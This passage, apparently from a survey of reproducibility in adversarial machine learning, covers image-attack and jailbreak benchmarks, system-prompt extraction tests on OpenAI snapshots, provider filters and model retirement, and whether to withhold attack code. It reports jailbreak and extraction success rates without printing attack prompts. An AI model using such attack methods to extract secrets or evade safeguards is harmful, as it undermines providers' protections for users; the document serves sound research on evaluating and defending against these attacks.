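RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier on which standard attacks tend to fail for the wrong reasons:

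- **Classifiers whose gradient is generally zero.** If a model rounds its input, for instance, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, and attacks that follow the gradient have nothing to follow.
- **Classifiers that use randomness.** The same image may get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Computing a gradient through all the steps is difficult or extremely expensive.

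Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could discourage research on the excluded defences. They would rather have reliable scores for some defences than inflated scores for all of them, and they promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test.

The three rules don't exclude every defence that hinders gradient-based attacks. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, satisfies them all, but tiny changes to the input make the model's output jump abruptly, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. The paper introducing it reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

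Square Attack uses much less information about the model than the gradient attacks, yet it had succeeded on many images where they had failed, which suggested that the evaluation may have been unreliable. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run. Anyone can also submit a stronger evaluation of a listed model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy found so far next to AutoAttack's figure.

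### AttackBench

RobustBench holds the attacks fixed and compares defences. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead compares gradient-based attacks on the same nine classifiers. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, collected from six software libraries and from the attacks' developers, all run with default settings.

AttackBench limits each implementation to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. Counting passes instead of steps accounts for implementations that do more work in each step, such as certain versions of two older attacks that make two backward passes where one would do. AttackBench counts the passes through the target model, stops the attack when the budget runs out, and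 keeps the best altered image found.

#### The optimality score

A success rate at one perturbation limit hides how an attack performs at other limits. AttackBench therefore records the smallest successful change $d_i$ that attack $a$ finds for each image $i$, with $d_i=0$ if the classifier was wrong from the start. At a limit of $\varepsilon$, robust accuracy $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images with $d_i>\varepsilon$. Plotting it against the limit gives a falling curve, and a good attack has little area under its curve:

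$$A_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(d_i,\varepsilon_0)$$

The two expressions are equal because each image adds $1/n$ to the height of the curve until the limit reaches $d_i$.

Cinà and colleagues then construct an imaginary best attack that uses, for each image, the smallest change that any tested attack found. Let $A_*$ be its area, $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest limit at which it breaks every image, and $\rho$ the classifier's accuracy without an attack. The optimality score is

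$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}$$

(The printed formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$, which would be zero, in place of $\rho$, but the accompanying text describes this term as accuracy without an attack.) An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known change on every image, and 0 if it breaks nothing within $\varepsilon_0$. Its overall score is the average over the classifiers.

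Suppose two attacks are run on a classifier that labels four test images correctly. The table gives the smallest change with which each attack succeeds on each image, in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4.50 |
| Attack B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Best of both | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4.25 |

At the usual limit of 8/255, both attacks have a success rate of 100%. Their optimality scores are very different:

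$$\xi_A=\frac{8-4.5}{8-4.25}\approx0.93\qquad\qquad\xi_B=\frac{8-6.25}{8-4.25}\approx0.47$$

If a third attack then breaks image 4 with a change of 6 steps, $\varepsilon_0$ falls to 6 and A's score drops to 0.89, although A hasn't changed. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the project by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, explains that the organisers can make this update from stored results without rerunning the old attacks. A quoted score therefore needs a date. The score also measures only the distance to the best attack anyone has tried, so if all the attacks share a weakness, they can all score well.

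#### One attack in several libraries

The largest gaps were between versions of the same attack. With a limit on the sum of all the changes to a CIFAR-10 image, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, scored 26%. Their ordinary success rates, measured with no limit on the size of the change, were nearly the same, at 100% and 98.8% of images.

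Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, so it uses up its passes before looking for smaller changes. With the more common limit on each colour value, the scores were much closer, at 97.5% and 77.5%.

An attack's original code isn't always the best version. On ImageNet, with a limit on how much each colour value could change, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library but only 39.1% in the original code. The two versions optimise different measures of success by default. A researcher who used the original code would have had a very weak baseline.

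These scores come from default settings under one budget, so a low score doesn't show that a program is faulty. ART's version might do well with five times as many passes. But researchers often use the defaults when they run someone else's attack, so the comparison is realistic. Some programs did have bugs, including three that crashed under certain conditions.

Attacks that use the same number of passes can have different running times. Two similar attacks used about 1,990 passes each, but one took 282 seconds and the other took 692.

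### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Jailbreak benchmarks also have to fix the requests and the judge. idvorkin-ai-tools' *HarmBench*, a summary of one widely used benchmark, lists 510 requests: 200 standard, 100 about copyright, 100 with additional context and 110 involving images. A language model trained for the purpose judges the answers. HarmBench also supplies its own implementations of the attacks, much as Jailbreak Foundry's harness does.

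Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) standardised the evaluation in *JailbreakBench* but not the attacks, because they expected attackers to adapt their methods to each defence. The benchmark's 100 harmful requests are all different and can all be fulfilled in text, unlike those in some earlier collections. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same subject, so a defence can't score well simply by refusing to discuss that subject. The shared code also sets the system prompt, the conversation format and the target model's decoding settings.

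To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. The team chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, so anyone can keep using the same judge, while OpenAI can change GPT-4.

#### Stored prompts and answers

Researchers enter an attack by submitting the prompts it uses. The project's instructions, as recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench*, call for one prompt per request for each of two victim models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, or 200 in all. The benchmark's code sends the prompts to the models and judges the answers. Its archive stores each prompt with the answer, the verdict and some details of the attack.

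Besides applying a different judge to the saved answers, a second team can try the old prompts on a new defence. Chao and colleagues warn that this gives only a lower bound on the defence's vulnerability, because nobody wrote the prompts for that defence.

The archive is less helpful for comparing query budgets. The submission instructions don't limit how many prompts researchers may try before choosing one to submit, and researchers decide whether to have their queries counted. Two attacks can therefore rank equally on the leaderboard even if one needed five attempts per request and the other needed thousands. JailbreakBench removes differences in requests, victim models and judges, but not the differences in query budget that caused much of the trouble in the jailbreak papers described earlier.

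#### Use and upkeep

None of the three older projects was changing much when last checked. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed no changes to RobustBench's code since March 31 or to JailbreakBench's since April 4. In May 2026, SourcePulse's automatic summary, *HarmBench by centerforaisafety*, dated the project's last change to a year earlier and labelled it inactive.

People still use parts of these benchmarks, and a judge or a set of requests can be useful without an active leaderboard. RobustBench's software had about 2,100 downloads in a month and JailbreakBench's about 320. Hugging Face's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench* listed some 13,500 downloads for HarmBench's main judge in June 2026, well after work on the rest of the project had slowed.

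Jailbreak benchmarks lose more value than image benchmarks when nobody updates them. CIFAR-10 and the classifiers trained on it don't change, so testing a new attack on a 2021 classifier is still meaningful. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B date from 2023, and a jailbreak's success on them is poor evidence about the models people use in late 2026. Jailbreak Foundry and the MLCommons benchmark cover newer models.

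### Checking that an attack ran properly

A leaderboard scores each model but does not always show whether the attack worked as intended. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents six automatic tests for this.

| Test | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Part of the defence blocks the gradient |
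| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by at least 10% on average | The gradient is a poor guide |
| Silent success | The attack found a successful change but returned a later, unsuccessful one | A fault in the attack program |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Too few steps, or a bad step size |
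| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | The attack ignored part of the defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The search got stuck |

Researchers should run the first two tests, which need only a few images, before the full attack. They should check the next three afterwards, and use the last if the attack still fails for no obvious reason. Silent success affected a standard attack in the four most widely used attack libraries of the time. AttackBench avoids it because the benchmark itself keeps the best result.

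Pintor and colleagues applied the tests to seven published defences, using 100 images for each. They repaired each attack by hand according to the warnings, and also ran two versions of APGD without adjusting them. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Defence | Original attack | Better of the two APGD versions | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 1% |
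| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one warning, and the two sound evaluations included for comparison triggered none. This is encouraging, but most of the seven defences were already known to have flawed evaluations, and two sound examples are too few to show how often the tests raise false alarms.

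False alarms may be a problem for the sixth test. Pintor and colleagues also examined six well-regarded robust models, five of them from RobustBench, and the test gave a warning for all six. Their conclusion that all these evaluations were unreliable seems too strong, because a search that gets stuck when it can change an image without limit may still work well within 8/255. For one of the six, by Carmon and colleagues, the test gave warnings on four of ten images. Years later, RobustBench still listed that model's robust accuracy at AutoAttack's figure of 59.53%, although anyone could have submitted a lower one.

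Pintor and colleagues point out that the tests detect only known kinds of failure, so finding none doesn't prove that a model is robust.

### Standard attacks and attacks designed for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues, who broke the thirteen defences mentioned earlier, make the main case against fixed benchmarks. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Passing a fixed set of attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will stop the next one. Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence, which avoids this problem but also means the attack can't be part of a standard test.

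The thirteen case studies by Tramèr and colleagues support the argument, since no single strategy would have broken all the defences. One defence detected altered images by adding noise and measuring how the model's output changed. It caught ordinary attacks because their images were either too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack whose images responded to noise as natural ones do, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. AutoAttack can't run on many defences that reject suspicious inputs. Its creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely.

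Other cases among the thirteen support standard tests. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence used several similar attacks with only ten steps each. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy from 48% to 7%, mostly by using larger steps, more steps and repeated runs, and a newer attack reduced it to 0%. The unadjusted APGD attacks in the table above also reduced it to 0%, so a compulsory run of AutoAttack would probably have exposed the problem before publication.

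The same table gives a rough idea of how far standard attacks can be trusted. APGD did about as well as the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. RobustBench's rules would exclude two of the other three, because one transforms images at random and the other compresses them in a way that blocks the gradient. The third is k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that led to AutoAttack's warning. Seven defences are too few for a firm conclusion, but Croce and colleagues' approach depends on this pattern.

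RobustBench's website says that nobody can standardise adaptive attacks and describes standardised and adaptive tests as complementary. Tramèr and colleagues want authors to include simple standard attacks as a sanity check. The two sides disagree mainly about how far to trust a good score on standard attacks. Croce and colleagues think it is usually an accurate estimate for the defences they admit, while Tramèr and colleagues would put little weight on it without a serious attempt to break that particular defence. The second view seems safer for a new kind of defence, but AutoAttack is probably good enough for another variation on well-studied training methods.

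#### Ageing and tuning

A fixed set of attacks can also become outdated. AutoAttack dates from 2020, but its main component, APGD, has remained effective so far. In AttackBench's 2024 comparison on CIFAR-10, two versions of APGD ranked first and second among attacks limited in how much they could change each colour value. Among attacks that alter only a few pixels, a method from 2024 scored 98.4% and the next best 85.3%, so a benchmark built on the older attacks would have overstated robustness. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. Until then, pinning AutoAttack's version at least lets readers identify which test produced a score.

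Tuning to the benchmark is harder to rule out. A team can run AutoAttack on dozens of versions of a defence and submit whichever scores best, without intending to cheat. Letting anyone submit stronger attacks is the natural remedy, but someone has to make the effort. For the top three CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's 2021 leaderboard, additional attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because the defences' own authors ran those attacks, which combined AutoAttack with one similar method.

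Tramèr and colleagues also claimed that no automatic tool could ever evaluate defences comprehensively. Language-model agents have since made that less certain. In the AutoAdvExBench study described earlier, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of research defences by writing an attack for each one. A future benchmark could fix the agent, its instructions and its computing budget instead of the attacks. Two runs on the same defence might then produce different attacks, so the organisers would have to run the test several times and keep the lowest robust accuracy.

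## Attacks on models whose weights are not public

Researchers who attack a commercial language model can't release its weights or put it in a container. Their programs send prompts to the provider's computers and receive text back through an interface called an API. The provider can change or withdraw the model, and may add filters and instructions that outsiders never see. Authors can still make parts of the result checkable, but they first have to state exactly which model they attacked, and most have not done so.

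### How precisely papers identify their models

A provider often sells several dated versions of a model, called snapshots, under one general name such as GPT-4. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined how precisely 72 papers identified the language models they used. The papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading conferences on security and software engineering. About half studied the security or safety of language models, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

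In 53 papers (73.6%), the details were too vague to identify the models exactly. In another nine, this was true of only some of the models. None of these 62 papers discussed the problem.

One missing detail was enough for a paper to fail the standard. A paper that gave the exact version of a downloaded model but left out its quantisation level counted the same as one that said only "ChatGPT", so the 73.6% doesn't show how many papers were that vague. Even careful authors can't supply every detail for commercial models. Evertz and colleagues describe the quantisation of the GPT models in their own experiments as "not disclosed by provider".

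### Snapshots of the same commercial model

To see how much the missing details matter, Evertz and colleagues ran the same test on ten snapshots of OpenAI's models. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the answer, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful.

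| General name | ASR of each snapshot, oldest first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

If a paper reports an attack on "GPT-3.5 Turbo", the name could refer to either of the first two snapshots, and the attacks worked more than three times as often on the newer one. The gap is 11.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so chance can't explain it. The result also shows that newer snapshots aren't always harder to attack.

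Evertz and colleagues also call the differences between snapshots of the other models notable, but those for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are small enough to be chance. The drop for GPT-4o, from about ten successes to one or two, is probably real. The test therefore gives one striking example of a snapshot effect, but doesn't show that every new snapshot changes the success rate. It also can't identify the cause, because the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots may differ in training, quantisation or both.

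A commercial model used as the judge can vary in the same way. In another experiment by Evertz and colleagues, one GPT-4 snapshot recognised 82% of the hateful tweets in a labelled collection, and a later one only 41%. If a paper says only that "GPT-4" scored its jailbreaks, readers can't tell which snapshot was the judge, which adds to their uncertainty about the victim model.

### Two copies of CodeLlama

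Readers can also be unsure which version of a public model a paper used, because people distribute copies of the same model at different precisions. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on copies of CodeLlama 7B, a model for writing code, from two sources. These were Ollama, a platform for running models on one's own computer, and TheBloke, the name under which Tom Jobbins publishes quantised models on Hugging Face.

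| Bits per weight | ASR, Ollama | ASR, TheBloke |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.52% | 67.35% |
| 3 | 40.95% | 70.41% |
| 4 | 15.49% | 58.16% |
| 5 | 18.61% | 62.24% |
| 6 | 15.69% | 61.22% |
| 8 | 14.29% | 63.27% |
| Not quantised | 18.21% | 19.39% |

The two 8-bit copies differ by 49 points, which the number of bits can't explain. The copies may also differ in quantisation method, the software that runs them, prompt format, or even the CodeLlama variant they were made from. Evertz and colleagues describe the gap as a difference between inference engines (programs that run models), but their experiment doesn't separate that explanation from the others.

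The rise in the success rate for TheBloke's copies, from 19% to 63%, looks more like a side effect of some other change, such as a different prompt format, than an effect of quantisation. It already appears at 8 bits, the mildest quantisation in the table, yet Ollama's 8-bit copy was slightly less vulnerable than its unquantised one. TheBloke's results also hardly change between 8 bits and 2, whereas an effect of precision should normally grow as precision falls.

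The test of TheBloke's copies may also have been smaller than the paper states. All seven success rates in that column correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 98 attempts, not 1,000. With 98 attempts, the standard error of the 63.27% rate would be about five points, still far too small to explain the gap.

Comparing copies of a model from one source gives better evidence about quantisation. The attack success rate for Ollama's CodeLlama stayed between 14% and 19% down to 4 bits, then rose to 41% at 3 bits and 70% at 2. Llama 3.1 8B also had its highest rate at 2 bits, 32%, but the rate for its 8-bit copy was 10%, compared with 21% for the unquantised model. Ollama's 2-bit copy of Llama 2 7B had the lowest rate of all, below 2%. Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantised models appear more vulnerable, which fits two of these three cases. Extreme quantisation can evidently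 change an attack's success rate a great deal, but whether the rate rises or falls seems to depend on the model.

Even these comparisons assume that copies from the same source differ only in precision. A cleaner experiment would take one set of weights, quantise it to each level by the same method, and run every copy with the same software and prompts. Careful records would also help, though they are easy to get wrong. Evertz and colleagues' appendix of exact model versions lists Llama 2 twice and omits CodeLlama, presumably because of a labelling mistake.

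### What can change under the same name

Readers learn less about a commercial model from its exact snapshot name than they do about a downloaded model from its file hash, because the provider runs the commercial model as part of a larger system. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models. The update made some of Claude Opus 4.1's responses worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025, while the version name stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes intermittent problems between August and early September to three infrastructure bugs. A team that tested an attack during those weeks could have recorded an unrepresentative success rate even if it recorded the model name correctly.

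Results can also depend on how researchers access the model. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, led to six weeks of complaints about its quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes affected neither the API nor the weights. Evertz and colleagues therefore ask authors to state whether they used the API or a web interface.

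Providers may add their own instructions to the prompt. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer, even after supplying a different system prompt. Changing the date altered many answers in the GPU experiments described earlier, and researchers can't hold it constant when the provider inserts it.

#### Filters and substitute models

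Filters probably matter more for jailbreaks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, separate classifiers checked every request and could block those about offensive cybersecurity or biology (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). The API reports a refusal whether a classifier or the model declined the request, but another field usually identifies the classifier's blocks.

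Users can also have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked requests. Researchers who use this option and check only the text of the answers may credit their jailbreak with a success against Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 wrote the answer. They should save the full response, because it records which model answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex go to the less capable GPT-5.2 and the request logs show which model responded.

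Suppose an attack sends 100 requests, the filter blocks 40, and 12 of the other 60 succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is 12% against the whole service and 20% for the requests that reached the model. The ASR against the unfiltered model is unknown because the model never received the 40 blocked requests. The 12% figure suits a claim about the deployed service, but authors should report the number of requests sent, blocked and successful so that readers can see what the filter contributed.

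The filters also change, and Anthropic has kept revising Fable 5's safeguards since its launch. Access can depend on the user as well. OpenAI may temporarily restrict a user's access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and it warns that this will sometimes affect legitimate security research. Two teams could therefore send the same prompts to the same snapshot on the same day and get different results. If a restriction begins halfway through an experiment, the later attempts are not comparable with the earlier ones.

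### How providers retire models

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get only two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a retired model fail. In USENIX Security's first 2026 cycle, artifact evaluation ended more than 60 days after authors learned their papers had been accepted. Anthropic could therefore retire a Claude model after a conference accepts a paper but before the evaluation committee runs the paper's code.

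Researchers can no longer query GPT-3.5 Turbo, an often-attacked model, through OpenAI's standard API. Both the StrongREJECT study and Jailbreak Foundry attacked it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for the snapshot with the 4.63% ASR and October 23 for the one with 16.11%.

By that date, eight of the ten snapshots in the secret-key test had reached their scheduled retirement dates. The other two, both versions of GPT-4o, will follow on January 14, 2027, according to OpenAI. Evertz and colleagues put their code, instructions and Dockerfiles in a permanent archive, as advocates of open release ask. But less than a year after their paper appeared, another team can't use these to repeat the comparison between the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots.

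A provider can also retire a model that carried out the attacks. The agents in the AutoAdvExBench study included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025, and Claude Opus 4, which it retired in June 2026.

#### Automatic routing

Google sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one instead of returning an error. Since October 8, 2026, it has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, reports that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. Some old scripts will stop working because the newer model accepts different settings. Others may run normally but print an attack success rate for the newer model instead of the one originally tested.

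Providers handle retired models differently. Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 models in June 2026, and its *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as turning a model off completely. Google says a request for a retired model on its cloud platform typically returns an error. An error is much better for researchers because they can't mistake it for a result.

Some models are available for only weeks. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on October 13, 2026, and Releasebot reports that requests for it will go to another model from December 15, nine weeks later. General names are even less stable. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at one model in January 2026 and another in May, so a paper that gives only this name doesn't identify the model it attacked.

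### Substitutes for the weights

Authors can't replace the missing weights, but they can provide other things that let readers check particular claims.

| Substitute | What others can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot, access method and date | Whether a new test uses the same version of the model | The result itself, once the model is gone |
| All prompts and full responses | The judge's verdicts and the ASR calculation | Whether the attack would work again |
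| A parallel run on a model with public weights | Whether the attack code gives the stated ASR on that model | The ASR on the commercial model |
| Repeated runs with a measure of uncertainty | Whether a difference exceeds normal variation between runs | Mistakes that affect every run |
| Researcher access to the retired model | The attack, by running it again | The effect of filters and hidden prompts that no longer exist |

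The parallel run is the most valuable evidence when a paper claims that a method works on language models in general, and the commercial result only illustrates that claim at one point in time. If the paper instead claims that a particular service was vulnerable in a particular week, the saved responses may soon be the only evidence left.

#### Saved prompts and responses

With only a saved transcript, a second team can judge the model's responses again, but it can't rerun the attack with a bug fixed or more attempts allowed, or find out whether the result was a fluke.

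Authors need to save failed attempts as well as successful ones, because otherwise nobody can recalculate the success rate. A second team can also send the saved prompts to the model's successor, but that tests a different claim. If the prompts fail on the successor, the original result may still have been correct.

#### A parallel run on a public model

Testing the attack on a model with public weights gives a second team a result it can reproduce in full. It can also help explain a failure to reproduce the result on the commercial model. Suppose a paper reports success rates of 80% on a commercial model and 60% on a public one, and a second team gets 20% and 60%. The team's copy of the attack evidently works, so the commercial service has probably changed. If the team instead gets 20% on both, it should first look for a mistake in its own set-up.

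However, the public model can't substitute for the commercial one. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers extended, or probably extended, at least some findings to models without enough evidence. Success rates in Jailbreak Foundry also varied widely from model to model. The CodeLlama results show why authors must give the exact version, source and quantisation of the public model.

#### Repeated runs

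Researchers used to reduce random variation by setting the temperature to its lowest value. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, and Google deprecated its equivalent in July. Researchers also cannot control the provider's hardware, which can cause further variation. Repeated runs are therefore becoming more important for commercial models.

They should take place on different days. Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation of the ASR between dates and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs on the same date. If a team makes $R$ runs on each of $D$ dates, the standard error of the average is

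$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{DR}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_d$ is four percentage points and $\sigma_r$ is two. Twenty runs on one date have a standard error of 4.0 points, while twenty runs spread evenly over five dates have a standard error of 1.8. A team that made all its runs on one date would observe only the variation between runs and calculate a standard error of about 0.4. If that date had fallen during the faulty update to Claude Opus 4.1, the runs could have agreed closely and still been unrepresentative.

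#### Access to retired models

Of the five substitutes, only researcher access lets a second team repeat an attack on a retired commercial model. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make old models publicly available again. Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, is still available through the API by request. Anthropic intends to approve these requests liberally but has not committed to keeping every retired model available this way.

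OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, though a small university group might struggle to afford it. Anthropic notes that partner platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates, so a Claude model may stay available there longer.

Under all these arrangements, a company decides who may test its product for weaknesses. Providers could reduce this conflict of interest by giving conference committees access to the models tested in accepted papers for a fixed period. They would also need to preserve the filters and hidden prompts for researchers to check claims about the service as well as the model.

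## Whether attack code should be withheld

Withholding attack code is easiest to justify temporarily, while the code works against a service people use and the provider hasn't fixed the weakness. Permanent secrecy does more harm, because only people the authors choose can ever check the published success rate by running the code. The benefit is largely guesswork in both cases, since nobody seems to have measured how much misuse published attack code causes.

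### The case for restriction

Publishing an attack can document a weakness or make it easier to exploit. The test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is whether a release materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. A paper that reports a 90% success rate against a chatbot tells readers that the weakness exists, but a program that produces the prompts lets people exploit it even if they couldn't have built the attack themselves.

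When the code is released also matters. The company that runs a hosted model can usually block a jailbreak once it knows about it, but until then anyone with the code can use it. Telling one company may not be enough. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on code-search tools that was developed using a small public model and also worked on a commercial model from another developer. For models with public weights, no company can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

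Publishing a benchmark can also make its scores less reliable. Developers can train a model on public test prompts, which raises its score without making it more resistant to other attacks, or tune its answers to satisfy a public judge. MLCommons cites research which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

These arguments support different restrictions. An unfixed weakness justifies delaying release until the provider has fixed it. The risk of training on the test justifies keeping the code secret while the benchmark is in use, but it hardly applies to a paper that introduces a single attack.

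### The reply

Defenders need working code to test their defences, and reviewers need it to check whether an attack really works. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) complain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that an earlier attack on Android malware detectors came without code and that its paper omitted details needed to re-evaluate it. Chao and colleagues list withheld prompts and closed code among the reasons many jailbreak papers aren't reproducible.

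Secrecy can also hide errors. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that research on attacks that alter apps has overestimated success rates, because the tests didn't properly check whether the altered apps still worked. Of the ten earlier attacks it lists, five have public attack code, but none has public code for those tests. Even a team with the attack code therefore couldn't rerun the tests used to decide whether the attack had succeeded. Such tests are part of the judge, which authors could often publish even if they had good reasons to withhold the attack.

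Withholding code offers limited protection, because agents like those in *Jailbreak Foundry* can rebuild some attacks from the paper alone. When the paper leaves out important details, withholding the code will hinder researchers trying to reproduce the results as much as it hinders attackers.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons published its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026 without the attacks. The benchmark tests eight models with public weights on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each model receives the requests both in plain form and as rewritten by a jailbreak. MLCommons implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the results because of a limitation in its judge.

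The main measure is the resilience gap, the increase in the share of unsafe answers when the models are under attack:

$$\text{resilience gap}=18.65\%-11.08\%=7.57\text{ percentage points}$$

The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller ones, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. MLCommons suggests that these models may have failed to understand the rewritten requests or recognised the jailbreaks, or that the judge may have misread their answers.

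If the models did recognise the jailbreaks, keeping the list secret may not prevent developers from training against them. MLCommons took all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and developers can train on the same material. This also weakens the argument that withholding the attacks prevents misuse, although a tested collection with well-chosen settings would still save an attacker a lot of work.

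#### What MLCommons publishes

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories they belong to and how each category works in general | Which attacks it used, their settings and code, and the rewritten prompts |
| Judge | The stages of judging, the scoring rules and the measured error rates | The models that do the judging, their instructions and the thresholds |
| Results | Each named model's overall grade and resilience gap, and averages over all models for each harm category and attack category | Each model's results by harm category or attack category |

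The new version's results are more open than those of MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which didn't name the models it tested. For the new version, MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the most likely one.

MLCommons withheld each model's category results mainly because they weren't accurate enough. Each category has 24 requests, so a single answer changes a model's rate without an attack by more than four percentage points. The judge also gives only a yes or no, so MLCommons couldn't calculate a margin of error that included the judge's mistakes. It plans to publish more of these results once it can. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that the results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child abuse, so withholding them also hinders defenders.

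Authorised auditors and trusted researchers may inspect the withheld material under controlled conditions. MLCommons has so far mentioned only one such review, in which one of its member organisations examined the attack programs. The review is useful, but a member is less independent than a researcher with no connection to the benchmark.

#### How an outsider could check a score

Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the published rates. Without an attack, each harm category has 192 answers, from 24 requests to each of eight models, so the 1.56% rate for violent crime means three unsafe answers. Across all 11 categories, the rates add up to 234 unsafe answers out of 2,112, or 11.08%, which matches the published figure.

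The judge's error rates are harder to reconcile with the results. On a set of answers that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Suppose it made errors at the same rates in the main test, and let $\alpha$ be the true share of unsafe answers under attack. On average, the measured share would be

$$0.836\,\alpha+0.379\,(1-\alpha)\;\ge\;0.379$$

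At the error rate measured on the 859 labelled answers, the judge would flag about 38% of answers even if all of them were safe. The published rate under attack is 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged far fewer safe answers in the main test. The labelled answers came from only 15 requests and may have been unusually hard to judge. Someone with the answers from the main test could label a sample and measure the true error rates. Without those rates, nobody can tell how much of the 7.57-point gap comes from the judge making different mistakes on rewritten requests.

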